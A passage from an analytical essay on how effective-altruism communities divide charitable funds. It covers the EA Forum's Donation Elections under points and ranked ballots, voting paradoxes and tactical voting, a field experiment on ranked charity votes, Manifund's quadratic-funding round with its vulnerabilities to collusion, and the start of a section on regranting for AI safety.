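The Long-Term Future Fund lasted until only four candidates were left. MIRI was the tenth to go out.

| Candidate | Points at first count | Voters who gave it points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 13% | 41% | $12,848 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 10% | 28% | Fourth |
| Animal Welfare Fund | 9% | 33% | $10,657 |
| Charity Entrepreneurship's fund | 9% | 37% | $11,351 |
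| MIRI | 3% | 11% | Tenth out |

The Long-Term Future Fund would have received roughly $11,000 if the three leaders at the first count had shared the money, but Charity Entrepreneurship's fund, which started fourth, overtook it during the transfers. The Long-Term Future Fund had fewer supporters, though they gave it an average of about 36 points each, compared with about 24 from the supporters of Charity Entrepreneurship's fund. Transfers turn small amounts of support into large ones as other candidates are eliminated, so they help a candidate that many people like a little, whereas the S-Process tends to favour a lone enthusiast's choice.

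A commenter who traced the points of eliminated candidates through the published spreadsheet found that none sent points mainly to others working on the same cause. The largest gain the commenter noted for the Long-Term Future Fund came from the elimination of the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which sent it more than twice as many points as it sent to any other candidate. When the Long-Term Future Fund was eliminated, Rethink Priorities gained almost as many points as the other two winners combined. Candidates in the catastrophic-risk group had 22 per cent of the points at the first count but received no money. Global health candidates had 18 per cent and also received nothing directly, though some voters backed Charity Entrepreneurship's fund for the health charities it starts.

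Lizka tried other ways of counting the same ballots. In a rough ranked count, the Long-Term Future Fund again came fourth. When she counted a candidate as approved by any voter who gave it at least 10 per cent of their points, the winners hardly changed, but with a 20 per cent threshold the Long-Term Future Fund was back in the top three. She warned against trusting these quick checks too much. One voter who had concentrated their points objected that they would have approved of several charities to which they had given low scores.

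Some voters withheld points from AI safety even though they thought it was important. About a fifth of voters left comments, and some said they worked on catastrophic risks themselves but wanted to send money elsewhere, often because they thought other causes needed it more. One person working on AI risk voted for animal charities, partly to show that animals belonged among the movement's central concerns. Another voter thought ALLFED was the only candidate in the catastrophic-risk group for which small donors' money mattered much, since the others were short of talented people. Among MIRI's committed supporters, one trusted its leaders to choose the best grantmakers, and another hoped it would pass some of the money on to theoretical researchers who weren't on the ballot.

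The election therefore mostly compared causes, and it included too few AI safety candidates to show much about which safety projects voters preferred. More voters supported the Long-Term Future Fund than MIRI, but that may only mean they would rather leave the choice to a grantmaker.

The 28 per cent of voters who supported the Long-Term Future Fund could have guaranteed it a place by each giving it 99 points out of 100. It would then have held more than 27 per cent of all points throughout the count and received at least $9,000. This would have been enough because the candidate in last place can have at most a quarter of the points when four remain, and less when more remain. Many of these voters presumably preferred something else and wouldn't have wanted to do that, but a group of just over a quarter of the electorate that agrees on a favourite can win it a share under this rule, whatever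 everyone else does.

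## 2024–2026: The change to ranked ballots

The Effective Altruism Forum replaced points with ranked ballots for its second Donation Election, in November 2024, because the organisers wanted a much simpler system. Voters no longer had to decide how many points to give each candidate, and they could rank as many or as few candidates as they liked.

As before, the Forum eliminates the weakest candidate each round until three remain, and those three share the money in proportion to their support. But each ballot now counts in full for the voter's highest-ranked remaining candidate, and moves to the next remaining choice if that candidate is eliminated. The count continues even if one candidate has more than half the votes, which is when political elections that use ranked ballots usually stop counting.

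The Forum also stopped counting exhausted ballots toward candidates the voter hadn't ranked. In 2023, the software had split those ballots' points equally among the remaining candidates. In 2024, 126 of the 485 voters ranked none of the three winners, so their ballots had no effect on the final shares. Under the old rule, the leading candidate would have received about $250 less.

Before the 2024 vote, a user asked what would happen in a tie. The organisers first considered keeping the vote open a little longer, and then splitting the money four ways. Another user pointed out that ties are more likely in the early rounds, when choosing which candidate to remove can change where later ballots go. The organisers decided to break ties at random.

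### A second choice that nobody ranks first

In the earlier example, 100 voters each had to choose two candidates under the points rule. Forty preferred A, 35 preferred B and 25 preferred C, and all had D as their second choice. In the ranked version of this example, each voter ranks only their first and second choices.

| Stage | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 40 | 35 | 25 | 0 |
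| After D goes out | 40 | 35 | 25 | – |
| After C goes out | 40 | 35 | – | – |

D is eliminated first because nobody ranks it first. When C is eliminated, its ballots can't transfer to either remaining project, so A and B share the money 53 per cent to 47. When voters assigned points honestly, D received 76 per cent and A the rest. By the values those points expressed, all three groups are now worse off. The result is worth 32 to an A voter instead of 44.8, 28 to a B voter instead of 30.4, and nothing to a C voter instead of 30.4. C's voters can't prevent this by ranking D first, because D would then have 25 ballots against B's 35 and still be eliminated.

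The points rule gives almost the same result as the ranked count if all three groups give their favourite 99 points and D only 1. D starts with 100 points to C's 2,475 and is eliminated first. C is eliminated next, and A and B split the money 52.5 per cent to 47.5. The small difference from the ranked count comes entirely from the old rule for exhausted ballots.

A ranking therefore has much the same effect as a points ballot on which the voter has concentrated their points as much as possible. This is fairer to honest voters, because nobody can gain an advantage over them by exaggerating the gap between a first and second choice. But few people concentrated their points in 2023, so by switching to rankings the Forum also gave up useful information about how strongly people felt.

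D is eliminated because no one ranks it first. But a candidate that many people rank second or third can do very well if it has enough first choices to survive the early rounds. *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024) gives the example of Rethink Priorities, which only 32 people ranked first. It was the most common fourth choice, and it received the most money.

### The results in 2024 and 2025

The 2024 fund came to $25,599, about a quarter less than in 2023, although more people voted. These are the three winners and the top three runners-up:

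| Candidate | First choices | Ballots ranking it anywhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 32 | 249 | $9,484 |
| Animal Welfare Fund | 60 | 251 | $8,271 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 36 | 260 | $7,844 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 44 | 187 | Fourth |
| Pause AI US | 43 | 166 | Runner-up |
| Wild Animal Initiative | 24 | 192 | Runner-up |

Pause AI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, came closest to winning money for AI safety. It had more first choices than two of the three winners, but fewer people ranked it at all than ranked any other candidate in the table. The Long-Term Future Fund had lost in much the same way in 2023. Only 43 of the 166 people who ranked Pause AI US put it first. If 122 of them, just over a quarter of all voters, had done so, it would have been guaranteed a place.

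Pause AI US also had determined opponents. A commenter found that ten of the 44 people who had ranked every candidate put it last, while no other candidate came last on more than five of these ballots. The commenter thought most of the pattern was probably noise, but suspected that a surprisingly large minority considered the group harmful. Another commenter noted that the comments on its work ranged from "pivotal" to "net negative". This kind of opposition doesn't affect the elimination count, because ranking a candidate last hurts it no more than leaving it off the ballot.

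Rethink Priorities' winnings could have supported some work related to AI. One project it described was a $60,000 survey of Americans' views on the possible sentience of AI systems, but the winnings would have covered less than a sixth of the cost, and the survey was not a safety project.

Turnout fell to 314 in 2025, when the fund was $15,213. *Donation Election 2025 Winners* (Tremlett, 2025) reports that the Animal Welfare Fund got $6,694, while the Shrimp Welfare Project and the Against Malaria Foundation got $4,260 each. No AI safety organisation won anything. Only 44 people donated, and about a third of the fund was matching money from the Centre for Effective Altruism.

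There seems to be no public announcement of an election for the 2026 giving season, or of the rule it would use. The 2025 announcement came on 24 October, about a month before voting opened.

### When extra support makes a candidate lose

Ranking a candidate higher can hurt it. Suppose 17 people vote on three candidates, and the count continues until only one candidate is left. In the second column, the two voters who had ranked B first and A second put A first instead.

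| Ranking | Original ballots | After two voters move A up |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 8 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 5 |
| **Who goes out first** | C | B |
| **Final count** | A 11, B 6 | C 9, A 8 |

On the original ballots, C is eliminated first and its five ballots go to A, which wins easily. When the two voters move A up, B loses two first choices and is eliminated instead. B's four remaining ballots then go to C, which wins. A loses because two more voters supported it, and those voters get the candidate they like least.

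The same thing can happen when three candidates share the money. If two more candidates join, each with 20 supporters who rank nobody else, the new candidates share the money with A on the original ballots and with C after the two voters change their minds. A's share falls from 30 per cent to nothing. This happens only in a close contest, and voters who can't see the other ballots would have little chance of predicting it.

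### Letting voters watch the count

Once 100 people had voted, a banner on the Forum's front page showed the current top three candidates, and anyone could expand it to see those ranked lower. Voters could change their rankings as often as they liked until voting closed.

When a user expanded the list to show a fourth candidate, the software had to put that candidate back into the count and return the ballots that had moved from it to the others. The published shares imply that Rethink Priorities had 133 ballots at the end of the 2024 vote, the Animal Welfare Fund 116 and the Shrimp Welfare Project 110. With the Against Malaria Foundation back in the count, they would have had 106, 105 and 100. Most of Rethink Priorities' lead came from the last transfer, so expanding the list could easily change the order of the leading candidates.

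The organisers explicitly allowed tactical voting. They gave the example of a voter who ranks the candidate in fourth place first, although it is not their favourite, because they much prefer it to the candidate in third.

Suppose the last four candidates have 110, 105, 90 and 85 ballots. Six supporters of the leader prefer the fourth candidate to the third, so they rank the fourth first. The leader is still safe with 104 ballots, but the fourth candidate now has 91, so the third is eliminated instead. The six voters have given up a little of their favourite's share to choose who joins it. But supporters of the third candidate may see the change on the banner and respond in the same way, so whoever changes their ballot last has an advantage.

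To discourage last-minute changes, the organisers kept the exact closing time secret and said only that voting would end on 3 December. One user pointed out that staff who knew the time could take advantage of it, and suggested that they not vote after the evening of 2 December. In 2025, the staff who knew the deadline made a similar commitment.

Another user asked why anyone would encourage tactical voting in an election with real money. When someone else asked whether tactical voting was good, a commenter was unsure, but said the main reason to allow it was that nobody could detect it. That is a good reason not to ban tactical voting, but a weaker reason to publish standings that make it easier. Another commenter argued in defence that the election probably mattered more for encouraging discussion and learning the community's preferences than for distributing the money, and that live totals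 kept people involved. But tactical ballots are worse evidence of those preferences.

Many voters missed a harmless way to use the standings. Anyone who had ranked only losing candidates could have added one of the leaders at the bottom of their ballot without hurting the candidates above it. One extra ballot for the Shrimp Welfare Project would have moved about $49 to it. If all 126 voters with exhausted ballots had added it, its share would have risen from 31 to 49 per cent. A commenter was surprised that so many people had not chosen between the main contenders, and guessed that they had voted once and never looked again.

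A participant in the *Donation Election Discussion Thread* complained instead that people picked organisations they had heard of or that belonged to their own "team" of causes. This voter mostly cared about the long-term future but deliberately ranked some unfamiliar projects higher, including one on reducing crime. Published standings may worsen this problem by drawing attention to the candidates that are already ahead.

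### Who can vote and who can stand

Voters in 2024 needed a Forum account created before 22 October, almost four weeks before voting opened. In 2025, the cut-off was the moment the organisers announced the election. *Giving Season 2025 Announcement* (2025) explains that this was meant to stop people from opening accounts to get extra votes. People with several accounts could vote only once, and donors still got no extra votes, according to *Donation Election Fund Rewards and Matching*. *Vote in the Donation Election 2024* (2024), the EA Forum's voting page, warned that the organisers could ban anyone who voted from more than one account.

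The cut-off also limits late recruitment, since a charity that emails its supporters during the vote gains nothing from those without an account. It could still recruit people with old, rarely used accounts, so the organisers added a rule against mobilising blocks of voters by anything other than rational persuasion. They could cancel suspicious votes and, in some cases, ban the people responsible. This left them a lot of discretion, because an enthusiastic post by a charity's director may be both an argument and a call to supporters.

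They had even more discretion over candidates, because the voting page let them revoke a candidacy for any reason. Tremlett (2024), in *Meet the candidates in the Forum’s Donation Election (2024)*, told voters that a few candidates might disappear after final checks and that he would not announce which ones. He didn't want a removal to put donors off, since eligibility depended mostly on legal status. *Meet the Candidates* (2025) repeats this warning and adds that a few more candidates might join after voting began. Ranked ballots handle a removal well because each ballot can move to the voter's next choice, but people who have already voted have to come back to rank a late addition.

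Users could no longer nominate a candidate by raising $50 for it, as they could in 2023. According to EA Forum's *Donation Election (2025)* (2025), an organisation had to publish a post about how it would use extra money, and had to either be a registered charity in the United States or Britain or have one that could receive money on its behalf. The charity requirement excludes some small or informal AI safety projects unless they find a host charity.

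### The case for comparing every pair

The most persistent critic of the new system objected that it counts only the top remaining candidate on each ballot. With many candidates, supporters of similar ones can split their first choices, and the count may eliminate a candidate that most voters prefer to those that remain.

The critic wanted to use the whole ranking to compare each candidate with every other. The elimination count had removed D, even though D wins all of these comparisons. Among the 100 voters, D beats A by 60 to 40, because B's and C's supporters rank D and leave A out. D also beats B by 65 to 35 and C by 75 to 25.

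The Forum publishes anonymised ballots, so the critic could check whether this had happened in 2024. The three winners would have been the same under the critic's method, with the Shrimp Welfare Project first, because 50.3 per cent of voters preferred it to Rethink Priorities and 50.9 per cent preferred it to the Animal Welfare Fund. The Animal Welfare Fund beat Rethink Priorities with 50.2 per cent. With 485 voters, two of these three margins were about three ballots or fewer.

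Each of the three winners came first under a different way of counting the ballots. Rethink Priorities had the most ballots when three candidates were left. If the elimination count had continued, the Shrimp Welfare Project would have been eliminated next, and the Animal Welfare Fund would have won. The Shrimp Welfare Project beat each of the other two in head-to-head comparisons. With support so evenly divided, I wouldn't read much into which of them received the most money.

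Pairwise comparison can also leave no candidate unbeaten. On the 17 original ballots, A beats B by 11 to 6, B beats C by 12 to 5, and C beats A by 9 to 8. One common remedy is to ignore the narrowest victory, which leaves A in first place. A also wins this way after the two voters move it up, so their support no longer hurts it. But by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, voters can still sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings under any such method.

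Pairwise results also have to be converted into dollars, and the critic knew of no established method. The critic suggested adding up each winner's percentages against the other two winners and dividing the money in proportion to the totals. This would have given the Shrimp Welfare Project $8,636, Rethink Priorities $8,490 and the Animal Welfare Fund $8,473. Rethink Priorities would have received slightly more than the Animal Welfare Fund despite losing to it head to head. Rethink Priorities would also have had the largest change from the official result, a loss of about $1,000.

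For AI safety projects, a more important difference is that pairwise comparison counts low rankings. The ten people who ranked Pause AI US last would have counted against it in every comparison. The method therefore suits a community that wants to avoid controversial grants more than one that wants to back its most committed members' favourites. It also relies on voters ranking their lower choices carefully. Only 44 people ranked every candidate in 2024, and in 2025 one voter complained that swapping two organisations on a phone also added rankings for every organisation listed above them.

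### A field experiment with charity votes

The effect of ranked ballots on voters' behaviour is hard to judge from the Forum's elections, because everyone in a given year used the same rule. In *Vote to Give*, Liu randomly assigned voters to different rules. In September and early October 2024, undergraduates at Texas A&M University could vote in five weekly contests for a $500 donation to a charity, and 1,963 took part at least once.

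One group voted for a single charity. A second ranked the charities, and the count eliminated the weakest and transferred their votes until one charity won. A third filled in the same ranked ballot, but only their first choices counted. Comparing the second and third groups separates the effect of transferring votes from any pleasure people take in ranking the charities.

Liu first surveyed 426 other students about 15 charities and simulated all 455 possible three-way contests. The simulations helped identify contests without an overwhelming favourite, including some in which similar charities would split the vote. In the third week, the environmental charity Cool Earth won under single-choice voting against two veterans' charities, although it would have lost to either of them alone. When votes could transfer, most of those for the weaker veterans' charity moved to the stronger one, which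 won. Ranking therefore protects against one kind of vote-splitting, and several AI safety groups on one ballot could benefit in the same way, although it can't save a candidate like D.

Liu then looked at how many first-time voters returned for the next contest. On average, 22.1 per cent of those in the ranked elections came back, compared with 16.2 per cent under single-choice voting and 14.8 per cent when only first choices on the ranked ballot counted. The estimated increase over single-choice voting was about 11 percentage points in the second and fourth weeks and 8 in the third. Liu found no significant difference in the first week, when the charities had no clear political leaning.

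The extra participation came mainly from people who had ranked the winner second. They were more likely to return if their second choices could count than if they had filled in the same ballot but only first choices counted. Liu thinks they felt their votes had made more of a difference. Simply being able to express a ranking did not seem to bring anyone back.

Liu treats the estimate as an upper bound, because the contests were chosen partly to make an effect easy to detect and students may find ranked ballots easier than other people do. The study also had far fewer participants than the 9,372 planned in its registration, *Expressive Voting and the Effect of Voting Rules* (Liu, 2023). A simple comparison of return rates found a significant difference between ranked and single-choice voting only in the fourth week.

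Choosing one of three charities is also very different from dividing money among three of 38. On the Forum, turnout rose by 42 per cent in the first year of ranked ballots and then fell below its 2023 level. The candidates, the size of the fund and the live standings may all have affected turnout more than the type of ballot did.

In the final contest, the one most like the Forum's live standings, five charities competed and half the voters saw survey results showing each one's popularity. If people were voting tactically, those who saw the results should have been less likely to vote for the weaker charities. The slides for a talk on the study, *Vote to Give* (Liu, 2024), report no significant difference in the overall distribution of votes. Support for one charity, Friends of Animals, did differ (*p* = 0.0468), and Liu takes this as evidence that single-choice voting encourages more tactical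 voting than ranking does.

That is weak evidence. Even if the survey results had no effect, five independent comparisons would produce at least one *p*-value below 0.05 more than a fifth of the time. Only 423 people voted in that contest, and they were split between two voting rules and by whether they saw the survey results, so a fair amount of tactical voting could have gone unnoticed under either rule.

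## 2024: Matching small donations by quadratic funding

In August 2024, three months before the Forum's first ranked election, Manifund asked much the same community to allocate funding by donating instead of voting. Manifund used *quadratic funding*, a rule that matches donations based more on the number of donors to a project than on the size of their gifts.

Sponsors usually match gifts at a flat rate. New York City, for example, has matched small political donations six to one. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed a rate that depends on how many people give. If a project's donors give *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project should receive

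total = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

The sponsor pays the *match*, which is this total minus the gifts. A project with only one donor, who gives $100, gets no match, because the square root of 100, squared, is 100. If four donors give $25 each, the project receives (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)² = $400, so the match is $300.

Multiplying out the square gives the $300 as a sum over pairs of donors. Each pair adds twice the square root of the product of their gifts, which is $50 here, and four donors make six pairs. The sponsor in effect pays for every pair of people who support the same project.

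### Why the square works

Suppose another dollar for a project would be worth five cents to each of 100 people. Together they would gain $5, but nobody spends a dollar to get five cents back, so the project doesn't get the dollar. This is free-riding, and it gets worse as the number of people who benefit grows.

Under the formula, if all 100 donors have given the same amount, one more dollar from any of them raises the project's total by about $100. The donor now gets about $5 of value for $1 and keeps giving until another dollar for the project is worth only one cent to each person. At that point the project has the right amount of money, because another dollar would do just $1 of good for all 100 combined. Buterin and colleagues prove that the same holds when donors differ in how much they care.

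The proof assumes that each donor is one real person who decides independently and spends their own money. It also assumes that the value of one project doesn't depend on another, and that each extra dollar does less good than the last. The sponsor must pay whatever match the formula requires, and donors must disregard that cost when they give. For example, 1,000 gifts of $10 would require a match of almost $10 million.

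### Dividing a fixed pool

Sponsors have limited budgets, so Buterin and colleagues suggest paying each project the donations it received plus a fixed fraction of its full match. The fraction is set low enough for the total match to fit the sponsor's budget.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts | 100 of $10 | 10 of $100 |
| Total under the formula | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Full match | $99,000 | $9,000 |
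| Match from the $10,800 pool | $9,900 | $900 |

The pool covers a tenth of the full match. If donors treat that fraction as fixed, and each project has many donors, they stop giving when another dollar for a project is worth about $10 to all its donors combined. Every project is then underfunded to the same degree, so moving money between projects would gain little.

But the fraction isn't really fixed. A new gift to Q raises Q's claim on the pool and lowers P's match. This matters most when there are few donors. A commenter on *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* doubted Manifund's claim that the rule was theoretically optimal, and described two players who would together do best by funding charity B, although one could gain by switching to A.

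Suppose each player has $100 to give away. The first values a dollar to A at 10, the second values a dollar to C at 10, and both value a dollar to B at 6. In the right-hand column, the sponsor divides $200 in proportion to the projects' totals under the formula.

| What they fund | Value to each with an unlimited match | Value to each with a $200 pool |
|---|---|---|
| Both fund B | 2,400 and 2,400 | 2,400 and 2,400 |
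| The first funds A, the second funds B | 1,600 and 600 | 3,200 and 1,200 |
| The first funds A, the second funds C | 1,000 and 1,000 | 2,000 and 2,000 |

With an unlimited match, the sponsor pays the $200 only if both players give to B, so a player who switches loses the match. With a fixed pool, the sponsor pays the $200 anyway, and a player who switches moves half of it to their own favourite. This tempts both players to switch, which leaves both worse off. The fixed pool alone is enough to cause this problem here, although the commenter suspected that it arose because players could not keep the money.

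### EA Community Choice

An anonymous donor gave Manifund $200,000 for the round. Manifund handed out half as credit for members of the effective altruism community to direct, and used the other half as the matching pool. Anyone in the community could claim $100, plus $100 for each of seven signs of involvement, up to a total of $800. These signs included organising a local group, pledging a tenth of one's income, and having at least 100 points of "karma" on the Forum. The credit ran out within hours. People could also give their own money, which counted towards the match.

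Manifund's page for the round, *EA Community Choice*, shows 340 participants. It defines a community project loosely, as one that helps people learn about effective altruism, meet others in the movement or do more good. Its examples include AI safety courses, research camps and an office in Serbia, as well as podcasts, forecasting websites and animal groups. Manifund also suggested that people reward projects for the benefit they had already received from them, whereas SFF's judges assess the value of giving a project the next dollar.

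Manifund described its match as proportional to a project's total under the formula, without subtracting the gifts. In the example of P and Q, this would move only about $80 from P to Q, but it would also give a project with a single donor a small share of the pool.

The payment record, also titled Manifund's *EA Community Choice*, lists matches for 54 projects that add up to $99,230. These are the four largest and three of the AI safety projects further down:

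| Project | Match |
|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $24,628 |
| Act I, a study of AI models talking to each other and to people | $14,830 |
| Connect For Animals | $14,216 |
| New Roots Institute, which campaigns against factory farming | $10,071 |
| MATS | $1,501 |
| Stipends for PauseAI's local volunteers | $703 |
| WhiteBox Research's fellowship on how AI models work inside | $575 |

The top four projects got 64 per cent of the matching funds, and half of the 54 projects got less than $500 each. Most of this concentration comes from the squaring in the matching formula. If every gift had been the same size, the top four would have needed only about 30 per cent of the gifts to get that share. Lightcone's match was 16 times as large as MATS's, as expected if Lightcone had received four times as many gifts of equal size.

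Excluding Lightcone and Act I, ten projects clearly about AI safety shared roughly $4,100. I don't think this shows how the community judged safety work, since MATS was competing as a community project against groups that many more people had used.

### What participants made of it

One couple shared a $600 allocation because the credit ran out before one of them could claim any. They spent three evenings reading every proposal and published their notes. They looked for a track record and concrete plans, and found the animal welfare proposals noticeably better prepared than the AI ones. One of them guessed that good AI projects might already have enough money and so have less reason to apply. The couple spread their money widely, partly because of the match and partly because they thought a signal of support was worth more than another $10.

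Donors attract more matching money under this rule by splitting their donations among projects. If four projects are equally popular, giving $25 to each attracts about twice as much matching money as giving $100 to one.

Another participant, who had missed the credit and used other money on the platform, was surprised by how much the wish to encourage people affected the choices. Volunteers ran many of the projects, some of them in poorer countries far from the movement's centres, and even a small gift would show them that others valued their work. Encouragement is a reasonable use of $50, but donations made for that purpose are a reason not to treat the number of donors as a measure of expected impact.

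Act I got its $14,830 only after an argument about whether it belonged in the round. According to Manifund's *Act I* page, Austin Chen first removed the project because it looked to him like research with a small group of invited participants. Its pseudonymous organiser, ampdot, replied that it brought new people into AI safety and had 20 to 30 participants, about as many as a small hackathon. Chen was persuaded and put it back. Dozens of supporters left comments. Some had taken part and said they had learned a lot, others mainly enjoyed the conversations posted online, and one donor liked the research but found it hard to follow and wanted better write-ups. A project with a large, friendly online following has an advantage under a rule that rewards many small gifts.

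Manifund doesn't seem to have published an evaluation of the round or run a second round. Beforehand, it said that a success might persuade larger donors to fund further rounds, and that it was open to changing the mechanism. Manifund announced the round twice in its newsletter, *The Fox Says*, in August 2024, and by late October it was asking small donors to support five projects directly.

### Spending money that isn't yours

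When people spend their own money, they stop giving once another dollar donated is worth less than a dollar to them. This makes donations from different people comparable, which the proof relies on. Someone with $100 of credit that they can't keep will give all of it away, even if they think every project in the round is mediocre. Their $100 attracts as much matching money as $100 from someone who would gladly have given their own money. The donations still show which projects a person prefers, but no longer show how much that person cares compared with other people.

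Credit therefore works much like votes, and Manifund gave some people more of it. Because quadratic funding takes the square root of each donation, a person with $800 has only about 2.8 times as much influence on the match as a person with $100, if both give everything to one project.

A commenter on Manifund's announcement advised donors to give a project X times as much as another if they thought it X times as effective. Under the matching formula, that split is too even. A donor's own contribution to the match grows with the square root of their gift, so the first dollar to a project attracts as much matching money as the next three combined. If two projects are equally popular but one is twice as effective, a donor should give it four times as much. If a donor thinks two projects are equally good, but the square roots of the gifts to one add up to twice as much, the donor should also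 give that one four times as much. Donors therefore have an incentive to favor projects that are already popular.

Another commenter objected that the advice also fails when the matching pool is fixed, because a donor who likes two projects makes them compete for the same money. A defender of the advice replied that the error would be small if each project was small compared with the pool, but one project ended up receiving a quarter of the pool.

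### False accounts, friends and favours

If each of Q's ten donors splits their $100 equally over four accounts, Q has 40 gifts of $25. The donations still total $1,000, but Q's full match rises from $9,000 to $39,000. Q's share of the $10,800 pool rises from $900 to about $3,050, and P's falls from $9,900 to about $7,750.

A fraudster who also runs the project can profit from the false accounts. Buterin and colleagues consider one person who poses as 20 donors when the sponsor pays a tenth of the full amount. They calculate that this person spends $20 in gifts of $1 and gets $40 back, and conclude that the fraud is profitable only with more than ten accounts. But their calculation omits the unmatched part of the gifts, which the project also receives under their own formula for a limited budget. With that included, the fraudster gets $58, and even two accounts make a profit.

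Friends can have much the same effect without breaking any rule. If Q's founder persuades 30 friends to give $1 each, Q's match from the pool rises from $900 to about $1,490. Their $30 moves nearly $600 to Q, almost all of it from people who care about P.

Donors can also trade support between projects. If a third project, R, had ten donors giving $100 each, like Q, all 20 donors could agree to give $50 to each of the two projects. Q and R would still raise $1,000 apiece, but from 20 donors instead of ten. Their matches would rise from about $830 to $1,500 each, and P's would fall from $9,140 to $7,800. One Forum user warned that many people would see such a trade as perfectly innocent, and asked Manifund to say what it expected of them. Another had assumed that trading was fine if each side cared a little about the other's project.

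Buterin and colleagues are somewhat reassured that colluders are tempted to cheat each other. Suppose 100 people give $1,000 each to a sham project, and the sponsor pays out $1 million, which they share equally. A member who secretly gives nothing saves $1,000 and loses only $199 of their $10,000 share. This protection disappears when people donate credit instead of their own money. A participant in Manifund's round saved nothing by breaking a promise to support a friend's project, and the friend could check because all gifts were public.

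Participants could also give to their own projects if they disclosed it. According to the couple who published their notes, most people with a project gave it nothing, and the few who did fund their own gave it everything. The couple disliked this because nobody learned anything about the project from it.

### What the defences cost

Manifund did little to prevent abuse. It relied mostly on what people said about themselves, planned quick checks that they were real, and watched for suspicious sign-ups. Its organisers defended this by saying that the sums were small, they trusted the community, and nobody could withdraw the credit as cash. For a later round, they considered asking each person to put in $10 of their own, which cheaters would lose.

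That seems proportionate for $100,000. Buterin and colleagues think the scheme can't work without an effective check on identities. They would also audit small groups that attract a lot of money, and fine cheats far more than they stole, to make up for those who aren't caught. Identity checks cost money, and strict ones would put off people who use pseudonyms, as several of Act I's supporters did. An account cut-off like the one in the Forum's elections is cheaper, but excludes newcomers. None of these measures solves the problem of the founder's 30 friends, because they are all real people.

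To deal with friends, a sponsor can pay less for donors who give together. The match is a sum over pairs of donors, so the sponsor can discount each pair according to how much their gifts overlap. One such rule, based on a later proposal by Buterin, multiplies a pair's match by

*M* / (*M* + overlap)

where *M* is a number the sponsor chooses and the overlap is the square root of the product of the pair's gifts to a project, added up over all projects. With *M* at $50, two of Q's honest donors have an overlap of $100, so the sponsor pays a third of their match. Two of P's donors overlap by only $10 and keep five sixths. Q's share of the pool falls from $900 to about $380, although nobody has colluded.

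The discount protects much less against false accounts. If Q's donors again split their gifts four ways, any two accounts overlap by only $25, and Q gets about $2,590. With the discount, cheating multiplies Q's match by nearly seven, compared with a little over three without it. The sponsor therefore still needs to check identities first.

For AI safety, the loss to honest donors is the greater worry. Buterin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is meant to build communities but, paradoxically, works properly only if donors don't already have close ties. They contrast a small town, where everyone knows each other, with an online crowd of strangers. AI safety is much more like the town. Its researchers share offices and friends, and they often like the same few projects for good reasons. A discount would reduce their matching funds whether they had colluded or simply agreed.

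Sponsors could also let people pay to reduce a project's total. The square root of each opposing payment would be subtracted from the sum. If five people paid $100 each against Q, the sum of the square roots would fall from 100 to 50 and Q's total from $10,000 to $2,500. Donors could then signal that a project is harmful, which neither SFF's curves nor the Forum's ballots allow, and anyone who spotted a fraud could act against it. But a project's rivals could also pay to reduce its total. The formula would need to treat negative sums as zero, because squaring them would produce a positive total. Manifund leaned against allowing opposing payments, which it thought would cause bad feeling and complicate the round.

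### When a project withdraws

If P drops out before the payout, the organisers can return its $1,000 in gifts to the donors or let them choose another project. P's $9,900 match goes back into the pool, and dividing the whole pool among the remaining projects would give Q all $10,800. That is more than the $9,000 Q would get from a sponsor with unlimited money, so a careful sponsor would cap Q's match at $9,000 and keep the other $1,800.

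P's 100 donors have no influence over this unless they give again. Unlike a ranked ballot, a gift doesn't record a second choice. The organisers could ask each donor to name a substitute in advance, then move the gifts and recalculate the match.

One project's participation can change what others receive by a large amount, even in a small round. If Act I had not taken part and its donors had not given to anything else, Lightcone would have received about $4,300 more and MATS about $260 more.

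Manifund let people change their gifts until the deadline. When someone asked about a project that had closed or might soon close, the organisers said they would pay the money to the organisation behind it, to spend as it liked. They published no rule for a project that withdrew after the calculation. About two years later, $96 came back into the account that had paid the match. A project testing messages about AI risk had received the same amount, but the account records no reason for the payment. The $96 was still in the account afterwards, along with $770 that Manifund had never paid out.

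### No round for AI safety alone

Manifund had offered to run a similar round for technical AI safety if someone wanted one. None appears among the funding rounds that Manifund listed in July 2026, and none seems to be known elsewhere, though a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. The method is still in use. Giveth's *Causes QF Round Results & Wrap‑up* (2025) describes a round with a $40,000 pool that the donation platform ran in autumn 2025. Donors gave to bundles of 5 to 50 projects, and an AI agent distributed the money among the projects in each bundle. Bundling has a large effect if the sponsor matches the bundle as a whole. Under the formula, two projects that each had 50 donors giving $10 would have a combined total of $50,000 if matched separately and $100,000 if matched as one.

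## 2023–2026: Separate budgets for trusted individuals

In 2023, a year before it handed out credit for EA Community Choice, Manifund began giving a few people much larger budgets to spend on AI safety. In this system, called *regranting*, donors pay into a pool, Manifund divides it into personal budgets, and each *regrantor* decides alone which projects to support. A project's total is the sum of what individual regrantors give it, with no algorithm or ballot to combine their judgments. By June 2026, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects.

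### Choosing people instead of projects

The main decision left to Manifund and its donors is who gets a budget. For 2025, Manifund wanted people who had spotted good projects early, could spare at least five hours a month, and had contacts that other funders lacked. It mostly avoided existing grantmakers, who already had ways to get projects funded. It made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview, partly because Longview rarely considered grants below $200,000.

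Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* puts the budgets at $50,000 to $400,000. Donors can let Manifund choose the regrantors, add to the budget of one they trust, or nominate their own. Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5 per cent to cover its costs.

After a regrantor picks a project, Manifund gets a grant agreement signed, sends the money, and arranges the charitable sponsorship that individuals and new groups often lack. Its staff also approve projects, but Manifund's descriptions of the programme do not mention anyone reassessing whether a project deserves the money. A public page lists the regrantor's name and the amount, usually with a written reason for the grant.

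### Getting there first

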